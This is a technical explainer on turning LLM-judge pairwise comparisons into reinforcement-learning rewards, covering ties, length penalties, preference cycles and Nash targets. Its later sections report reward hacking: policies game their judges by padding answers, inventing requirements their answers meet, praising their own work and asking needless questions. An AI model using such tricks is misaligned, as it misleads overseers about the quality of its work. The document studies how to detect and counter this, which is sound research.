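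Discarding the size of the score gap can also help when the judge misjudges it. Wang and colleagues tested this by converting their image judge's absolute scores into win rates, counting the image with the higher score as the winner of each pairing. This added no new judgments, but the drift toward dark images was much weaker than when they used the scores directly, so the conversion itself accounted for at least part of the benefit of pairwise rewards in their experiments. It probably helps by limiting the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, one image with an inflated score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while the image with the top win rate gets only 1.53 if there are no ties. The result comes from images and one judge's bias, but any team that already has absolute scores can repeat the test without extra judge calls.

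### Advantages made of noise

The conversions are least reliable when the responses are equally good. Suppose the judge must pick a winner for each pair of four equally good stories and chooses at random. In 24 of the 64 possible outcomes, the stories finish with three, two, one and no wins, as in the example. No outcome gives all four the same number of wins, because each would need one and a half. Forced choices in a group of even size therefore always produce nonzero advantages, and GRPO scales them to the same size as advantages that reflect real differences in quality, as it does with noisy absolute scores.

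In a group of eight, each response takes part in seven comparisons. If all seven are coin flips, its win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{7}}\approx 0.19$$

A response that is no better than the others can easily win five of its seven comparisons by chance. The standard deviation of win rates within a group gives some indication of how random the verdicts are. It is typically about 0.19 when every verdict is a coin flip and 0.33 when the judge orders all eight responses perfectly. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, and converting win rates to ranks removes it even before that step. If the training code only subtracts the mean, a group of coin flips still moves the policy, but a little under 60% as strongly as a perfectly ordered group does.

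### Ties, margins and filters

The simplest remedy is to let the judge declare a tie and give each response half a point. Zhou and colleagues point out that the two results of every comparison add up to one only if a tie is worth exactly half a point. ArenaRL's win-rate formula gives neither response any credit for a tie. If B and C tie in the example, half-points give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. ArenaRL's formula gives +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, which discourages B and C for tying.

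Counting ties as half a win works poorly with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose eight stories are compared in all 28 pairs, and every comparison is a tie except one. The win rates are 4/7 for the winner of that comparison, 3/7 for the loser and 1/2 for everyone else. GRPO gives the winner +2 and the loser −2, which are larger in magnitude than the advantages of the best and worst stories in a fully ordered group. Subtracting only the mean gives them about +0.07 and −0.07, which better reflects how little evidence one decisive comparison provides.

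De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, combine ties with this gentler scaling. They trained a small model to argue moral dilemmas and had the same model judge its own arguments. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. They then fitted the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties:

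$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

A larger $\nu$ raises the predicted rate of ties between close pairs. At $\nu = 1.5$, two equal responses each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%. A penalty keeps the strengths of undefeated and winless responses finite. Each response's advantage is its difference from the average of the other responses, without division by the standard deviation. If the order in which responses are shown decides every comparison, all the strengths are equal, and only a separate length penalty gives the responses different advantages.

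*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) pairs the responses at random and removes tied ones from the update. Giving them a reward of zero instead would still produce a nonzero advantage whenever the group's average reward isn't zero.

If the judge scores both texts, the builder can also find ties by setting a margin, such as half a point, and treating any smaller lead as a tie. The margin should reflect how much the lead varies when the judge repeats the comparison. This works only if a small lead indicates doubt, which it doesn't for a judge like Writing-Zero's, whose training rewarded wide leads. Zhou and colleagues' "soft margin" instead gives the winner a fixed value γ between 1/2 and 1, and the loser 1 − γ. In a full round-robin, this multiplies every win rate's distance from one half by the same factor, which GRPO's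 scaling cancels. The soft margin does matter in a Bradley–Terry fit, where it keeps one-sided records from producing extreme strengths.

Dropping whole groups helps only if the filter detects noise, but BRPO's filter detects lopsided results, which can mean that the reference was unusually good or bad. In the groups of 16 that Jia and colleagues use to explain the threshold, the filter drops the prompt if three or fewer responses beat the reference, or 13 or more. If the judge orders the group perfectly, seven of the 16 possible references give such a result, so the filter drops 44% of prompts. If every verdict is a coin flip, it drops only about 2%. A filter based on how many verdicts stay the same when the two responses are shown in the opposite order would better separate informative groups from noisy ones.

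### Intervals instead of single scores

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, use the uncertainty of each reward to weight every comparison. Their method doesn't ask the judge to compare responses. It estimates an interval for each response's reward and then compares the intervals arithmetically. To set the width, it measures how far the estimates missed the correct rewards on a small labeled set, and makes the intervals wide enough to contain the correct reward about 90% of the time. As the policy changes, labeled cases that resemble its current responses count more. If $c_i$ is the midpoint of an interval and $h_i$ is half its width, the advantage is

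$$A_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

Wide intervals shrink a comparison's contribution, and the setting λ determines by how much. If every interval has zero width, the formula reduces to subtracting the group's mean.

The weights can reverse the sign of an advantage. In one group from Lee and colleagues' training, seven of eight answers were correct. Six of the correct answers had the interval 0.71 to 1, the seventh had 0.48 to 1, and the wrong answer had 0 to 0.12. The seventh answer's midpoint was just below the group's average, so midpoints alone gave it a negative advantage. The interval method made the advantage positive because the wrong answer had a narrower interval, so the comparison with it counted for more. The change was tiny, from about −0.002 to +0.003, while the wrong answer's midpoint was 0.68 below the average.

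The setting λ = 1, used in the main experiments, also limits the effect. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two half-widths add up to at most 1, and even the most uncertain comparison keeps half its weight. The method still averaged 56.6% accuracy on benchmarks outside mathematics, compared with 52.9% for the next best method. But the questions in these benchmarks have correct answers, which supply the labels that set the widths. For short stories, a builder would have to collect human ratings and accept that raters disagree.

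### Adding format and correctness

Most training runs also check something that needs no judge, such as whether a report has the required structure. Yang and colleagues add 1 to the reward of every report in the correct format. Their min-max scaling affects GRPO only because they add this format reward to the tournament points. The scaling sets the gap between the best and worst report at 1, so breaking the format lowers a report's reward as much as falling from first place to last. Without the scaling, three tournaments among eight reports could give the top report nine points, and the format reward would have little influence.

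If the rule is applied to the four stories' win rates and only A, the best story, breaks the format, the rewards are 1, 1.67, 1.33 and 1. The advantages are then −0.90, +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90, so A gets the same advantage as the worst story.

A builder can instead standardize each reward within the group before adding them. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for several dimensions of preference. For a pass/fail check, however, the penalty then depends on how many responses pass. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the standardized values for a pass rate ρ:

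$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

If half the responses in a group pass the check, the advantage gap between passing and failing is 2. If seven of eight pass, the gap grows to 3.02, about the same as between the best and worst of eight ranked responses. The penalty for failing the check therefore grows as failures become rare, even though the check's weight is unchanged.

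Subtracting the mean also shifts the balance between win rates and ordinary rewards. In a group of N responses, each response's ordinary reward is part of the mean, so subtracting the mean removes 1/N of that reward. Win rates aren't reduced this way because their mean is always one half. Gao and colleagues show that this amplifies win rates by a factor of N/(N−1) relative to ordinary rewards. The factor is 1.14 in a group of eight, which a small change in weights can correct, but 2 in a group of two. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference in total reward, so one response gets +1 and the other −1 however close their total rewards are.

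Where correctness matters more than style, it may be safer not to add the rewards together. *Think When You Need* (2025) gives a general scheme in which the builder lists the possible kinds of pairs and sets the winner's and loser's rewards for each. For example, a builder could award 2 and −2 when only one response meets the format, and 1 and −1 when both meet it and one reads better. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents, compares only attempts with the same test result, so good style can't make a failed attempt beat a successful one. The judge looks for better progress among failures and cleaner work among successes.

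Zhou and colleagues use the tournament only when every response in a group gets the same checkable reward, as when all eight solutions to a mathematics problem are wrong. Their average score over six benchmarks was 46.3 with the checkable reward alone, 51.6 with tournaments for every group, and 53.5 with tournaments only for groups with identical rewards, about 45% of the total. Limiting tournaments to these groups also reduced the amount of judging. However, the best of eight wrong solutions gets a positive advantage, which helps only if the judge recognizes sound partial reasoning.

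### Controlling length

Ou and colleagues build length control into the comparison. A win counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and its value is the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 1,000-word story that beats a 900-word one gets 0.9 of a win, but it gets nothing for beating a 700-word story. The formula divides by the same number of comparisons even when some don't count, so an unusually short response also loses credit. A 600-word story that beats seven 1,000-word stories gets the same reward as one that lost every time.

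De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtract a penalty based on how many standard deviations a response's length is above the group's average. Within groups, this worked as intended. For an answer one standard deviation longer, it reduced what would have been a 0.30 standard deviation increase in advantage to −0.04. The answers still grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average during training. The penalty doesn't change if every answer in a group gets 300 words longer, because their distances from the average stay the same. The researchers think the wording the judge favored tended to come with longer answers.

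The effect of a fixed penalty per word wouldn't grow as answers get longer, because it depends only on differences in length within the group. A penalty that starts at a chosen word count and rises more steeply beyond it would put more pressure on long answers as the whole group gets longer.

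## Handling preferences that form cycles

Win rates, ranks and strengths all put responses in an order, but some sets of verdicts fit no order. In a true cycle, story A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a milder case, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C.

The milder case is a contradiction only if a tie means that two stories are exactly equal. Suppose stories A, B and C deserve marks of 7.8, 7.4 and 7.0, and the judge detects only gaps of half a mark or more. It will call A and B a tie, call B and C a tie, and correctly prefer A to C. A true cycle can't be explained this way, because no three marks could produce it.

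### Where cycles come from

One source of cycles is a judge that uses a rule to combine several criteria. For example, a judge might pick the story with the better plot if the plots differ by at least 1.5 marks, and the one with the better style otherwise.

| Story | Plot | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

The judge prefers story A to story B on style, B to C on style, and C to A on plot. If it had added up each story's marks, it would have ranked them A, B, C.

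Cycles can also appear when many people's preferences are pooled, even if each person is perfectly consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Three readers are enough:

| Reader | Favorite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, the two-to-one majorities form a cycle. A preference model trained on many annotators' choices can learn such a cycle, and a majority vote among several judges can produce one.

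Noise can also produce cycles. If the judge flips a coin to pick the winner of each pair among three responses, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so on average a quarter of triples will be cyclic.

Policies can form a cycle even when the judge ranks their individual responses consistently. Suppose one policy writes stories worth 2, 4 or 9 marks equally often, a second writes stories worth 1, 6 or 8, and a third writes stories worth 3, 5 or 7. If the judge always prefers the story with more marks, the first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. A cycle among saved versions of a policy therefore doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent.

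### How often judges produce them

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older judges on answers from three chat models at a time. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the judge's preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts.

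Position bias only partly explained the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its preferences. Giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Having it reason before the verdict weakened position bias but made cycles more common, and letting it declare ties increased both.

Brocai and Becker found that true cycles made up 0.0% of triples for all six judges, on both the reading passages and the student essays. Violations involving two ties made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. Mixed cases, in which A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie, never exceeded 4.9%. The counting method explains part of the difference from the earlier study. Xu and colleagues counted any average preference above one half as a win, however slight, while Brocai and Becker recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order.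 Brocai and Becker's rule would turn many weak cycles into ties.

Brocai and Becker, citing *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), attribute 85–90% of violations to ties. Wang and colleagues measured the share of response sets that contained at least one violation, again treating contradictory verdicts as ties. With GPT-4o as judge, it was 11.7% for sets of four and 24.3% for sets of five. They then used the judge's probabilities to settle these ties, which cut the rates to 2.8% and 6.0%. For example, if the judge favors A by 60% to 30% in one order and B by 50% to 40% in the other, with 10% for a tie each time, adding the two orders gives A 100 points, B 80 and a tie 20, so A wins.

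The judge's agreement with the human-checked labels also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5%. But the measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the label names a winner, which favors a judge that breaks ties. In training, a tie-based violation does no harm if the judge can't tell apart the responses in each neighboring pair, so reducing the number of such violations isn't a useful goal in itself.

Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that conflicting criteria are not the main cause of the observed violations. They had three open models judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. This should have removed most violations if conflict among criteria were the main cause, but between 17% and 20% of triples still contained one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the violation rate in sets of four was 44.7%, compared with 7.2% for overall verdicts in the main experiment, although the two experiments used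 different samples.

A run with a full round-robin and no ties can count its true cycles without extra judge calls. Every triple that isn't a cycle contains exactly one response that beats the other two. If response $i$ wins $k_i$ comparisons, the number of cycles is therefore

$$\binom{N}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i(k_i-1)}{2}$$

A group of eight responses contains 56 triples. If coin flips decided every comparison, 14 triples would be cyclic on average, and the maximum is 20. A count near 14 means the verdicts are mostly noise. If the count is low, the developer can judge the cyclic triples again in both orders to see which cycles persist.

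### One cycle under different schedules

Suppose stories A, B and C form a cycle, and story D loses to all three. In a round-robin, A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons and D wins none. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 each and D one of −1.73. The policy learns to avoid stories like D but doesn't learn to prefer any one of the other three, which is reasonable because the verdicts don't favor one over the others.

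In a knockout bracket, the result depends on the draw.

| First round | Final | Points for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| A beats D, B beats C | A beats B | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| B beats D, C beats A | B beats C | 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| C beats D, A beats B | C beats A | 1, 0, 2, 0 |

The champion is always the story that meets D in the first round, because the other match eliminates the only story that could have beaten it. Under the first draw, C gets an advantage of −0.90, the same as D, although C would have beaten the champion.

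Shuffling the draw, as Tournament-GRPO does, gives A, B and C equal points on average. With three repeats, however, each of the three possible draws occurs exactly once only 22% of the time. Otherwise the points are uneven, but these errors are random and tend to cancel over many groups. Seeding, by contrast, consistently favors one plan. If D is the bottom seed, it meets the top seed, which then wins the bracket. ArenaRL bases its seeds on comparisons with an anchor, so the winner of a cycle depends largely on those comparisons.

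Comparing every story with one anchor has a similar weakness. If A is the anchor, C wins while B and D both lose, so B looks as bad as D. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect when they ranked 20 chat models by win rate against a single baseline, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

True cycles can't explain this, because the models' overall win rates contained none. The researchers did find small departures from what a single ranking would predict. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Among closely matched models, such differences can change many models' ranks. Replacing the single baseline with a round-robin and a Bradley–Terry fit raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%.

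### What win-rate training aims at

A group's average win rate is always one half, so training can't raise it. Gao and colleagues show what training does instead. Let $p(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the current policy, with ties counting as half a win. This is also $y$'s expected win rate. The win rates in a group of $N$ responses add up to $N/2$, so the expected win rates of the other $N-1$ responses add up to $N/2-p(y)$.

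For any reward that depends on the group, Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO pushes on a response according to its own expected reward minus the average expected reward of the others. For win rates, this difference is

$$p(y)-\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{N}{2}-p(y)\right)=\frac{N}{N-1}\left(p(y)-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Training therefore makes a response more likely if it beats the current policy more than half the time, and less likely if it loses more than half. When the win rate is the only reward, the factor $N/(N-1)$ changes only the size of the step. The formula assumes that training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With division, the formula holds only approximately, because some groups get more weight than others.

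An ordinary reward gives each response a fixed value, and training tries to raise the average value. A win-rate reward changes with the policy, because a story that beats the current policy's stories may lose to those from a later one. Gao and colleagues show that the expected update is in general not the gradient of any objective, so training does not follow the steepest increase of any fixed quantity.

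Their argument uses a table whose entry for each pair of responses is the first response's chance of winning minus one half. Swapping the two responses changes the entry's sign. In a true gradient, making story B more common must change the push toward story A by the same amount as making A more common changes the push toward B. In this table, the two effects have opposite signs. The exception is when every entry is the difference between the two responses' fixed scores, in which case the win rate acts as an ordinary reward.

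Lacking an objective is not always a problem. The Bradley–Terry model also fails this test, because its win probabilities are an S-shaped function of the difference in strength rather than the difference itself. But under that model the strongest response always has the best chance of beating the current policy, so training keeps increasing its probability relative to the others. Problems arise when the response most likely to win depends on what the policy currently writes.

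### How a policy can go in circles

Suppose a policy writes only three kinds of story, A, B and C, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Swamy and colleagues derive an update for language models that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta p(y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities, where $\eta$ is the step size. With very small steps, the policy moves through the following stages and then returns to the start.

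| Stage | Share of A, B, C | Chance that A, B, C beats the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 25%, 65% |
| 2 | 30%, 10%, 60% | 25%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | 10%, 60%, 30% | 65%, 60%, 25% |

At stage 1, stories of kind A are common, so C does best and becomes common. B then does best and becomes common, after which A does best again. Each stage beats the one before it in 59.5% of comparisons, yet after three steps the policy is back where it began. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one would see steady progress. Comparing stage 3 with stage 1 reveals the cycle, because stage 3 loses 59.5% of the time.

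With larger steps, the policy drifts away from a mixture of stories and spends longer writing almost only one kind. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy pulls it back toward a mixture. Munos and colleagues cite a proof that self-play with this penalty eventually converges. But the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy assigns to any response it can write, which is tiny for long texts.

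Swamy and colleagues produced circling by training a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface with a preference based on where it finished. A finishing point lost to any point in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the point farther from the center won. During training, the robot's finishing points traced full circles. This shows that strongly cyclic preferences can cause circling. Language model judges produce far fewer cycles, and neither Swamy and colleagues nor Munos and colleagues demonstrated circling in a language model.

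### The Nash target

Both groups define a target that exists even when preferences form cycles. It is the policy with the best worst-case chance of winning against any other policy:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$. Munos and colleagues call the solution a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner.

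In the example with D, the target policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each. It wins half its comparisons with a policy that always writes A, and all its comparisons with one that always writes D. It has a win rate of at least one half against every possible policy, whereas a policy that always writes A loses every time to one that always writes C. No policy can guarantee more than one half, because any policy wins only half the time against a copy of itself.

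Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies from self-play approaches this target, even if the latest policy keeps cycling. The three stages in the table above average to a third each. Using that average would mean storing many versions of a large model and picking one at random for each prompt. In their experiments, they instead returned the single version that did best on validation data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

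Munos and colleagues avoid storing old versions with Nash-MD, the version of their method in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the final policy approaches the equilibrium of a game that also penalizes distance from the reference. After $T$ steps, the remaining distance, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

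where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Halving the penalty brings the equilibrium closer to the original target but requires about four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, and a neural network can't adjust its probabilities so freely.

In their summarization test, PaLM 2 Large compared the trained models' summaries. A model trained against a blend close to itself beat one trained by pure self-play 59.2% of the time. A model trained only against the starting policy beat the self-play model 21.1% of the time, so an opponent that improved during training clearly helped. The self-play model was about level with one trained the ordinary way on a reward model, winning 48.9% of comparisons.

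These results don't show that handling cycles caused any of the gains. The researchers didn't tune each method separately, and they say the test was not meant to show which method is best. The results do contain a small cycle, but the margins are so narrow that it could easily be chance: the reward-model policy beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat the reward-model policy 51.0% of the time.

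### A mixture or a single best answer

The main argument for the mixture concerns disagreement among people. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups who each care about only one pair of responses. The first group prefers C to A, the second prefers A to B, and the third prefers B to C. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model scores A slightly higher than B or C, and a policy trained to maximize that score always writes A. If the first group grows to just over a third and the other two remain equal, the policy switches entirely to C. The Nash target for the original population is 35% A, 30% B and 35% C, and it shifts only slightly as the groups change size.

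The mixture protects minorities only when preferences form a cycle or tie exactly. If 51% of people prefer A to each alternative, the Nash target is to write A every time, and the other 49% get nothing they prefer. The target coincides with the best response whenever one exists, which Swamy and colleagues count as a strength. This also means the Nash target does not generally fix a policy's loss of variety.

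Randomizing can also serve individuals badly. In the example above, a reader who dislikes A still gets it 35% of the time, even if the prompt makes that reader's taste clear. Training on reader-specific preferences would help more, because each reader's preferences may contain no cycle.

If the cycle comes from the judge's mistakes, a mixture of the responses in the cycle is not necessarily better than any one of them. Among three travel plans, for example, A might win on price, B on comfort and C on speed, but the traveler needs the plan that fits the request. Stating in the rubric which of these matters most can break the cycle. If the three plans still tie, always writing the same one is as good as alternating among them.

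## Checking that the policy is improving and not exploiting the judge

A policy trained on win rates gets the same average reward at the end of training as at the start. Other ways of converting match results into rewards produce a curve that moves, but the movement is a poor measure of quality. In Tournament-GRPO, eight reports share 21 points across three knockouts, and training rescales their totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If one report wins all three knockouts and another never wins a match, the average reward is 0.29. If the totals run only from 1 to 5, the average is 0.41, even though the only change is that the results are less consistent. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against using their reward curve to decide whether training has converged. Measuring progress requires fixed opponents and a judge that was not used in training.

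### Fixed opponents and a second judge

The easiest opponents to obtain are saved copies of the policy. They should include the starting model and a few versions from the middle of the run, because a policy that cycles through the same strategies can beat its latest predecessor every time without improving overall. An outside model adds a reference point that doesn't depend on the run. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained on round-robin win rates and tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o.

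The win rate against a much weaker opponent barely changes as the policy improves. Doubling the policy's odds of winning raises a 50% win rate to 67%, but a 95% win rate only to 97%. Reflection avoided this problem by using six opponents of varying strength on 455 prompts and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

If the training judge also decides these comparisons, a rising win rate can mean that the policy has learned to exploit that judge. The benchmark scores for Tournament-GRPO had this weakness because the same Qwen2.5 model judged both training and the benchmark. Yang and colleagues therefore rescored the reports with a newer Qwen3 model.

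| Reward (after one pass through the data) | Score from the training judge | Score from the unseen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Absolute scores for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 24.2 |
| Absolute scores for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 33.5 |
| Round-robin | 46.3 | 35.5 |
| Tournament, two repeats | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Tournament, three repeats | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| Tournament, four repeats | 46.3 | 43.1 |

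The lower scores don't indicate exploitation, because the unseen judge also scored the untrained model 18 points lower. The round-robin and the tournaments improved on that model by more under the unseen judge than under the training judge. However, the best method based on absolute scores fell behind GDPO, and the tournament with four repeats overtook the one with three. A developer who picked a setting by the training judge's scores would have missed the best one under the unseen judge. Both judges come from the Qwen family, so they may share preferences that this test can't reveal.

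### Fresh human comparisons

People have to check the judges from time to time. Reflection collected new human labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, using answers from its latest checkpoints and from outside models of similar strength. Five people compared each pair, and the label was the average of the three judgments that agreed most. They also rated qualities such as coverage, focus and tone.

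In the ratings, coverage influenced people's preferences most while the model's answers were weak, but focus mattered more once the answers became strong. A judge calibrated only on early answers would have kept favoring coverage. Reflection recalibrated its evaluation judge regularly, and the judge's final prediction of the win rate against another open model was within 0.2 percentage points of the human result.

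With 250 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so a test of this size can detect a collapse but not a small gain. The raters shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer, and they should see the two answers in random order.

### How a flaw keeps winning

Comparison doesn't protect a run from exploitation, because a flaw that the judge likes can win every match. Suppose a judge always prefers stories that end with a moral and calls any other pair a tie. In a group of eight, $k$ stories end with a moral. With half a point for a tie, the win rates are

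$$w_{\text{moral}}=\frac{(8-k)+\frac{1}{2}(k-1)}{7}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{no moral}}=\frac{\frac{1}{2}(7-k)}{7}$$

The gap between them is 4/7 for every $k$ from 1 to 7, so the reward for adding a moral is as large when seven stories have one as when only one does. The gap disappears only when all eight have one.

Length, confidence and flattery are worse because a response can always have more of them. Even when every story has grown to 900 words, a judge that favors length still prefers the longest. Comparing against a fixed reference answer limits the pressure to keep adding more, but when responses are compared within a group, they all change along with the policy, so the pressure continues.

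Mathematics problems make exploitation visible because their answers can be checked. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a judge weaker than the policy. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the average vote was the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. With an even weaker judge, exploitation set in faster.

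Kenton and colleagues point out that, without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The developer can partly address this by including some checkable items in the evaluation, such as research questions with known facts, even if the training tasks have none. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to point out errors to the judge. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, but only with a word limit on the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time.

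### Two judges over one training run

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the same divergence in creative writing, using a fixed "gold" judge in place of an answer key. They trained this 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories, with Reddit votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then used the smaller judges to train the policies.

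The researchers trained the policies with online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories, the small judge compared them in both orders, and the update raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Every ten steps, both judges compared the policy's new stories with those from other points in training, and the researchers fitted separate Elo ratings to each judge's comparisons. The table shows one run in which the policy and the small judge each had four billion parameters.

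| Judge | Elo at step 320 | Elo at step 460 | Implied chance that the later version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 1,808 | 1,971 | 72% |
| Gold judge | 803 | 501 | 15% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have continued training. The gold ratings changed a lot between neighboring checkpoints, falling from 577 to 501 in the last ten steps, so a developer would need several low readings to justify stopping a run.

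Larger policies reached their peak gold rating sooner. With a four-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning, the four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the eight-billion one around step 130, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses earlier. If so, checks scheduled for a small trial run may be too infrequent for the full-sized model.

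A judge's accuracy before policy training was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings, and those policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. In a separate test, a reasoning judge checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3% accuracy. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference in their results.

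The gold judge also gave only verdicts, and it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. A larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies and preferred the verdict-only group's story in 42, which is close to an even split.

### When the second judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues also used a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. After their main experiments, in which the judges gave absolute scores, they trained eight-billion-parameter policies on comparisons made by smaller judges trained on the gold judge's decisions. The policy trained with a judge that gave only verdicts exploited that judge severely, while the policy trained with a judge that had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning kept improving according to the gold judge. The latter policy scored 90.8% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public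 benchmark, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

The policy had learned to raise its scores by adding text aimed at the judge rather than by writing well. It invented requirements that its answer met and praised its own work. GPT-4.1, which judged the benchmark, tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's. Liu and colleagues found a similar trick in an earlier policy, trained on absolute scores, by reading its outputs. The trick appeared consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target it didn't stop it from working.

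This policy passed the tests against a fixed opponent and with a second judge. The second judge, GPT-4.1, was not fully independent because it came from the same company as the gold judge, and a judge from an unrelated model family might have been a better check. But neither study supports treating a high gold score as proof of quality. In both studies, the policies with the highest gold scores had trained with the small judges that most resembled the gold judge.

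Under absolute scoring, the gold judge's ratings increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A sudden jump like this is a warning sign, and a reason to read a sample of answers before concluding that the policy has improved.

### Reflection's three recipes

Reflection revised its conversation training recipe twice after detecting exploitation. Under the first recipe, ratings on the company's held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second recipe used stronger judges and stronger anchor answers, and the ratings no longer collapsed but soon leveled off. The third added fixes for specific exploits, and the ratings rose throughout training.

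The choice of anchor alone can cause a plateau. When the anchor answers were too easy to beat, the reward started close to its maximum. Answers from medium-sized models worked at first, but by the end of training the policy beat them too consistently. Rewards based on the strength of the judge's preference had the same problem.

To counter the judge's preference for long answers, Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. If the judge's five possible verdicts are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.05 per 100 words, an answer that is 500 words longer needs a verdict one step higher to receive the same reward. Reflection doesn't publish the rate it used. Too large a penalty would teach the policy to leave out useful material, so length needs to be monitored for answers becoming too short as well as too long.

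Another exploit came from a different part of the training, where some agent tasks required the model to ask the user for missing details. The model began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation as well. Reflection added one grader to flag unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-validation, and another to flag responses that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The company weighted each flag by how often human labels confirmed it, and multiplied the preference reward by the resulting factors.

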